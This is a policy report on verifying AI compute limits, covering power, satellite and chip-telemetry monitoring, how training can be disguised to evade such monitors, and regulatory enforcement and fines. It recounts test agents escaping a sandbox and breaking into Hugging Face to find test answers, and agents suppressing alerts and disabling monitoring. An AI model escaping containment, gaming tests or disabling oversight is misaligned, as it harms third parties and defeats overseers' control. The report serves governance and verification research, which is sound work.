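Using this much electricity would be conspicuous in a house but is ordinary for a commercial building, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. A training site stands out because it stays near its peak power use day and night, whereas most businesses average about half their peak. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. The smallest training sites average less than 50 kilowatts, so this result does not directly apply to them.

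Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each illegal farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. To find the theft, BC Hydro, the provincial utility, compared the power that entered each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

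The method works much less well if the chips share a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes this customer, the host, could conceal a site that uses up to a fifth as much power as the host itself. Officials could not detect such a site directly from grid data, so they would have to inspect possible hosts in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety agency OSHA makes each year.

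Large training sites are harder to hide. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that load. This estimate favours the evader, since at 40 percent utilisation the run would need about 40,000 chips and fewer sites would be large enough. However, those fifty sites generate roughly half of their power themselves, and Parshall does not consider off-grid power. AI is also hard to distinguish from other steady loads in electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw as much as 500 megawatts.

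### Satellite images

A government can photograph another country's data centres without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, an operator can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

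The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Nobody had tried to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that someone could deliberately hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

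Satellites are therefore better suited to the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than to the European one of 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips, which is too small to detect reliably, would take nearly eight years to reach the American threshold but less than ten months to reach the European one.

Infrared images can add evidence that a building is in use. A working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They also warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The Landsat-8 satellite records heat at a resolution of only 100 metres, and clouds often block its view, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, but thermal images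 are likely to be almost useless for monitoring data centres on the seabed, according to the same study, because the water disperses their heat.

### Shavit's scheme of snapshots and spot checks

All of these sources help to locate chips and estimate what they could do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme for finding out how chips were used, and later work on verification has built on it. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind had trained the year before. The scheme adapts an idea from nuclear inspections, which check that a country uses its equipment for permitted purposes.

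1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of them, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of everything the developer owns. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering.
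4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. Tests that may include repeating parts of the training show whether the transcript is genuine.
5. The inspector uses the transcript to check whether the run broke a rule, for example by exceeding a compute limit or using forbidden data.

A developer that refuses to cooperate at any step gives the inspector a reason to suspect a violation. Shavit intended the developer and the inspector to run the tests in a way that reveals only the result, so that the developer could keep its data and weights confidential.

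The inspector does not have to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If a fraction q of the developer's chips holds an incriminating fingerprint, the number of random checks s that gives a probability p of finding at least one is approximately

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 5,000 will hold at least one snapshot of the run after a month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds such a snapshot is then 0.0475, and an inspector who checks 48 chips has a 90 percent chance of catching the company. If the company used only 50 chips, the inspector would need about 4,800 checks for the same chance, so the scheme is better suited to large runs.

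A snapshot taken before a training run crossed the compute limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach at least twice the limit. A regulator could compensate by looking for runs that use half the compute it cares about.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of chips, so twenty million chips would require about 460.

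Shavit offered this as a design with unsolved problems, several of them serious. Many chips already in use lack the security features to protect the logs. Someone might learn to fake a transcript. The hardest problem for a regulator is that the same chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that leaves no model weights to record. Without a reliable way to recognise training, a regulator would have to exempt some chips, and a developer could try to use those for the forbidden run.

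### Recognising training from the outside

Workload classification aims to distinguish training from inference. Only training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which affects power use, memory use and temperature. An inspector may therefore be able to recognise training without seeing the code or data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 different workloads on nine types of chip, 1,404 runs in all, and built a classifier to separate training from everything else. They then alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier for five rounds. On kinds of disguise that were not in the data used to build the classifier, its accuracy averaged 92 percent, but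 it was much lower for a few of them.

The chip's own readings are convenient, but they pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could fake them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy for models it had not seen. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

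Both teams had to show their classifiers examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. To hide training from this check, a company must make it look like the specific work it has declared, which is harder than making it look unlike training. Over a day of recordings, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within three seconds.

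Inspectors may not have access to individual chips, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power supply of a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. A meter that takes two readings a second can detect this. The team tested the method on simulated data, not on data from a real data centre.

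| Study | Source of readings | Tested on | Detection of undisguised training | Detection under the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own sensors | 9 chip types, up to 8 chips together | 98.9% | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on power cable | One H200 | 94–100% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on power cable | One H200, one small model | 100% | At least 99.9% |
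| Kimpson and colleagues | Site's power meter | Simulation | At least 96% | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs over a day |

The disguises that were hardest to detect made training less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale experiments, the best disguise against the site meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. The slowdown and extra compute might deter a developer racing its competitors but not a government with a secret programme.

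The near-perfect score in Kimpson's experiment depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, the monitor may sound false alarms constantly, which at least alerts the inspector, but if the recording contains training, the monitor can miss training without any sign. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work made one kind of hidden training invisible to the monitor. The experiment also did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adapts.

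False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the table suggests, because a regulator would be looking for something rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. If ten of a provider's 10,000 jobs were hidden training, the classifier would probably find all ten but also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so only about 3 percent of its warnings would be correct. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving suspiciously at the same time. Nobody has yet shown how well this works on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

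Power readings are also a poor guide to the amount of computation. The energy an operation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these variations on A100s. They calculated how much hidden work an inspector could not rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the format of its declared work. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. With a schedule that matched the expected energy use, an operator could still hide a fraction of at least 0.41.

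Strict extra conditions, such as letting the inspector repeat the declared work, reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 5.9 percent of that is 4.6 × 10²⁵, still well above the European threshold. A power meter may therefore help to show that training is going on, but it cannot establish that a company stayed below a compute limit.

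### Verification in layers

Since each method has gaps, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed using several that fail for different reasons. They had agreements between rival states in mind, so they assumed an opponent with far more resources than a company. Their plan has six layers:

- Security features inside the chips keep records of what the chips run.
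- Devices on the network cables copy the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors estimate the total amount of work, while inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on computers they trust.
- Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations safely.
- Inspectors interview the people who run the data centres.
- Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

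Satellite images and public documents are only a supplement to these in the plan, because Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

If three layers of monitoring each miss 30 percent of violations, and their failures are independent, together they would miss only 2.7 percent. In practice, some layers share weaknesses. Sensors and network devices at a known data centre provide no evidence about an undeclared one, and a state that intimidates its engineers can weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

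The technical layers are mostly still plans. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research advances substantially. Later work has filled in some parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network-layer device, but only as a schematic design. The sensor layer is further along. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured false alarms in power-based detection of training. Experiments in the following months produced the first figures, though for single chips and simulated sites.

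Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of such schemes to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive as the number of sites grows, but it still works, and so does tracking new chips from the factory. But a hidden site eventually becomes too small to tell from an ordinary business. They also found that treaty proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones.

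A national regulator has an easier task than a foreign inspector because it can demand records from companies, utilities and landlords that the inspector would never see. It can also start with the layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as the most ready for use because they require no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company.

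## How a suspicion becomes a case

A regulator that suspects a violation has to prove it, and most of the proof is in the developer's own records. In 2026, European and American authorities demanded such records from several frontier developers. The best-documented case followed a July incident in which models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

### What starts an investigation

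California's SB 53 obliges developers to report on themselves. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model above the act's compute threshold must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary of the act, lists the incidents that count:

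- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls

If a model escapes and damages another company's property, the developer may not have to report it unless the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer in the process. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly can report later than one that monitors them well. Reports go to an emergency agency, but only the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can sue over a violation.

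Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries are normally due every three months. The EU AI Act separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

Employees may know of a problem long before the company reports it. SB 53 requires developers to set up an internal channel for concerns and forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations. These employees can sue the company themselves and seek an injunction. But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who looks after chips and notices an undeclared training run would have to rely on other laws for protection.

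In Europe, complaints go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Downstream providers build products on another company's model, so they can compare the developer's documentation with what the model does. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

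Watchdog groups and journalists have no such standing. They can compare what a company publishes with what it promised, and hope that an official takes up the matter. SB 53 gives private parties other than whistleblowers no right to sue.

An anomaly in a compute provider's records could also start an investigation, but neither the European Union nor the United States currently requires providers to report such anomalies.

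### From a conversation to a test of the model

The AI Office usually begins by meeting with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice. The office began holding them in 2025, a year before it could impose penalties, to clear up questions about how developers assess and reduce risks. It uses its formal powers when the meetings aren't enough.

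The first of those powers is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can demand the documentation that the law requires a developer to keep, and anything else they need to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

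Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model, so the AI Office cannot use it to obtain billing records from a compute provider. It would have to ask the developer for its copies, which are much weaker evidence if the developer is suspected of lying about a training run.

Documents also reveal only what a company has tested and written down. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the procedure. The Commission first adopts a decision specifying the kind of access it wants and a time limit. It may ask for access to the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, or a way to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can have every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

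Officials may also tell the developer to stop logging what they do with the model. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the evaluators ask and train the model to do well on them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it examines their ties to the developer over at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object if it doubts that an expert is independent.

Neither article lets officials compel an employee to be interviewed. Staff can speak in a dialogue if the company sends them, or use the whistleblower tool if it doesn't. This is a gap because many important facts, such as who knew about a risk and when, may never have been written down.

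The Commission may use requests and evaluations before deciding whether to open formal proceedings. If it opens them and intends to impose a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the Commission's file, though only the company's outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted version. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures earlier, based on a provisional finding of a violation.

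The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total. That is ample time for a case about a model already in use, but it is little help against a ninety-day training run unless the evidence is good enough for interim measures.

### The first European requests

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August 2026, three weeks after it acquired them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the requests to Monday, August 24. That fits Euractiv's August 26 interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), in which she said the requests were sent that week.

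The two later dates given elsewhere, August 29 and September 1, are wrong. August 29 is after the interview, and on September 1 Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported a written statement by Virkkunen about requests that companies had already received.

A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, as reported by Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. But according to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with European copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. Virkkunen did not name those developers.

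The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The security questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

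Virkkunen said some companies received no security questions because the Commission was already talking closely with them. The lower steps of an enforcement ladder should work this way, with companies that talk freely avoiding a formal demand and the Commission saving its effort for the others.

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" is misleading, since Article 91 obliges the developer to supply what the Commission asks for. It seems to refer to what happens if the developer does not answer. According to Euractiv, the Commission can then send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. Similarly, under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but can be fined for a false answer. A developer with something to hide is therefore safer ignoring the first request than lying in reply,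 and also gains some weeks.

By September the Commission's tone had hardened. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to withdraw models. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the broadcaster Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of August, so this was probably the same round of requests.

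Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and at least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, inside an environment that was supposed to have no way out. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to a letter that fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI on August 4, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

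The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the later lawsuit. By its own account, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, was also the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, on July 16, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). OpenAI followed on July 21. If SB 53's 15-day rule applied and OpenAI discovered the attack as late as July 16, it could have waited until July 31 to report it to California, ten days after its own public announcement.

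The rule probably did not apply. Nobody has reported a death or injury, so the attack would count as a critical safety incident only if the harm was catastrophic or the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The European duty seems to have worked better, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

Most American authorities had no such notice. The fifteen attorneys general cited news stories and Hugging Face's technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the agents. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents and protect employees who speak up. They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A letter like this is not binding,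 but it makes it harder for a company to explain later why it deleted documents.

On August 24 one of the fifteen, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), went further and announced a subpoena, a demand for evidence that a court can enforce. It was issued under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The subpoena defined the incident as the events described in the accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, plus any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that month, so the state did not have to know in advance what had happened.

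One of its sixteen requests asked OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any test of a model, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The same states had just asked OpenAI to protect employees who raise such concerns. The names would give investigators a list of witnesses, but employees who raised concerns in confidence may end up in a government file, and some may keep quiet next time.

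California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had leverage over OpenAI because he had cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 on the condition of a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. By early September the office had announced a formal investigation. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

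By Bonta's account, the subpoena produced little. OpenAI gave the office public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### The California lawsuit

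Bonta sued on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the whole community. It does not cite SB 53, but that law could still play a role, because a business practice that breaks another statute counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

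The choice of older laws makes sense because Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents, keep to them and report incidents, and it punishes lapses with civil penalties. The complaint asks for civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, which is an order to remove the danger. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question.

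The case makes two claims, the first of which is that the testing was dangerous. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were unpredictable, tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The complaint describes the attack as foreseeable and lists similar incidents discovered later, including intrusions into a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own internal systems.

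Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch, but Bonta alleges that it did not follow even its own internal policies. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone notes that the complaint cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models.

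This discourages companies from publishing their failures, since doing so gives prosecutors material and a company that says nothing may never face a case. A duty to report incidents reduces the problem by making silence a violation, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition. Most of the 80 losses of control may well fall outside California's definition.

OpenAI replies, in Boone's paraphrase, that the suit seems to single it out "over a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. It says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to.

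The reply doesn't dispute that the attack happened, and its main argument may not help OpenAI much. If every leading developer knew that agents could get out of control, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But no court has tested the allegations yet, and Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's precautions were poor and its assurances misleading, not merely that an experiment went wrong.

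### Broken promises

The clearest allegation under SB 53 came in September, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the act at least three times that year. The argument, as described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), relies only on published documents. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety framework but requires them to follow it. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it one of three tiers for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

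OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under its older rules, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. But the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so this answer is incomplete. OpenAI may still have assigned tiers internally, since promising to assess a model does not necessarily commit it to publishing the result. Only the attorney general can demand the records that would settle this.

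The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can pursue companies nationwide for breaking their promises. It can compel a company to hand over documents and compel its executives to testify. Testimony can fill the gap that the European powers leave, because a witness has to answer questions that no document covers.

The agency's authority rests on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, much like the trade-practices law that Alabama used. Neither requires a new AI statute, but claims of deception depend on what a company has told its customers, so investigators would have less to work with if a developer had promised little. SB 53 helps indirectly by requiring large developers to publish safety commitments, which a consumer-protection agency can investigate them for breaking.

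### The role of compute data

Compute data played no visible part in any of these cases. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems, the states read about it, and the Midas Project compared documents on OpenAI's website. None of the subjects Virkkunen described concerned the amount of compute used in a training run.

More data of that kind would hardly have helped. OpenAI was already well known to have a great many chips, and the alleged wrong was careless testing, not an undeclared run. A few hundred agents use little compute compared with what the company needs to serve the public. Workload classification would have identified their activity as inference, which is what a test of a finished model should look like. Records of network traffic might have revealed a problem, since an isolated test should send nothing to the outside world, but the developer is the natural party to monitor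 that traffic.

Compute helped determine which developers had which duties. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions in August, and the main test for that category is training compute. SB 53 also uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers. In both places, the threshold determines which companies officials may question about safety, but other evidence has to show what those companies did.

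These cases are a poor guide to how useful compute data could be against other violations, because they came to light only when agents broke into someone else's computers and the owner noticed. With a secret training run, no other company would find an intruder in its logs or have a reason to complain. Unless compute providers have to report large customers, a regulator will probably hear of such a run only if an employee discloses it.

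## Fines and criminal liability

The penalty depends heavily on which law the developer broke. The European Commission can fine the largest companies billions of euros. A Californian court can impose up to $1 million per violation, and the South Korean government can impose up to about $21,000. None of these three laws provides for prison sentences, but American export-control law, which covers AI chips, does.

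### The maximum fines

| Law | Conduct that can lead to a fine | Who sets the fine | Maximum | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Court of Justice of the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own safety framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | Higher state courts |
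| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same as in California | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Higher state courts |
| China's data and cybersecurity laws | Mishandling personal data, neglecting network security | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data, 10 million yuan for network security | Administrative review or a lawsuit |
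| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Failing to tell users about AI, having no local representative, ignoring a corrective order | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Objection to the ministry, then a court |

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines only for intentional or negligent violations, so a company that took reasonable care should escape one. The Commission considers how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, for example in a code of practice. A misleading answer to a request for information carries the same maximum fine as a violation of the safety rules. Appealing is risky because the Court of Justice can increase a fine, reduce it or cancel it. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model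 providers*.

Under SB 53, the court sets the penalty by a single criterion, the severity of the violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* on Public.Law. But smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue yet could therefore fail to report an incident without risking this penalty, although the attorney general might still sue it under the older Unfair Competition Law.

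New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest". The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* mentions a further penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures.

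China has no general AI statute with its own scale of fines. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services leave most penalties to older laws, which mainly cover data and network security, not dangerous training runs. Fines under those laws can still be large. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), more than 4 percent of its annual revenue. It also fined Didi's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each.

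Accounts of South Korea's AI law differ on what can lead to a fine. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry fines only companies that ignore its orders. But Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* cites Article 43(1) of the act, which also allows fines for failing to tell users about AI or failing to appoint a local representative. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection as another ground.

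The disagreement has little practical effect for now. The ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Shortly before the law took effect, the government also believed that no existing model met the threshold for the law's safety duties.

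### Billions or a million

Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reported revenue of about $400 billion for 2025. The maximum European fine for a company of that size is 3 percent of annual revenue, or about $12 billion. Alphabet takes in that amount in about eleven days, and the Californian maximum for one violation in about 80 seconds.

The AI Act bases fines on the turnover of the whole group, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains. Alphabet's maximum fine therefore depends on all its revenue, most of which comes from advertising. An independent developer with the same models and a twentieth of the revenue would face a maximum of $600 million for the same violation.

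The fixed amount of €15 million sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover below €500 million, because it exceeds 3 percent of that turnover. A developer that earns €200 million a year could therefore be fined 7.5 percent of its turnover. The fixed amount partly makes up for the weakness of turnover-based fines against young companies, but €15 million is still a small sum for a start-up that has raised billions.

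California's $1 million penalty is small even for the smallest companies it applies to. A developer with annual revenue just above $500 million would pay about 0.2 percent of it.

### What counts as one violation

The maximum fines in California and New York apply to each violation, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million in California and $7 million under New York's scale. If a company failed to report 80 legally reportable incidents, the maximums would be $80 million and $238 million.

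The penalty clause of SB 53 does not define a violation. If a developer publishes a required report 90 days late, a court could count the delay as one violation or as one for each day, which would make the maximum penalty either $1 million or $90 million. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the maximum fine the European Commission could impose on Alphabet.

Older consumer laws set much lower penalties per violation, but courts may count more violations under them. California sued OpenAI in San Francisco's Superior Court, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted ten misleading statements as ten violations, the maximum penalty would be $25,000. If the judge instead counted each customer who read them as a violation, a million readers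 would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion.

Californian courts have accepted high counts of violations before. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had set $1,250 for each misleading communication and counted hundreds of thousands of them. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so the question of how to count violations will arise there too.

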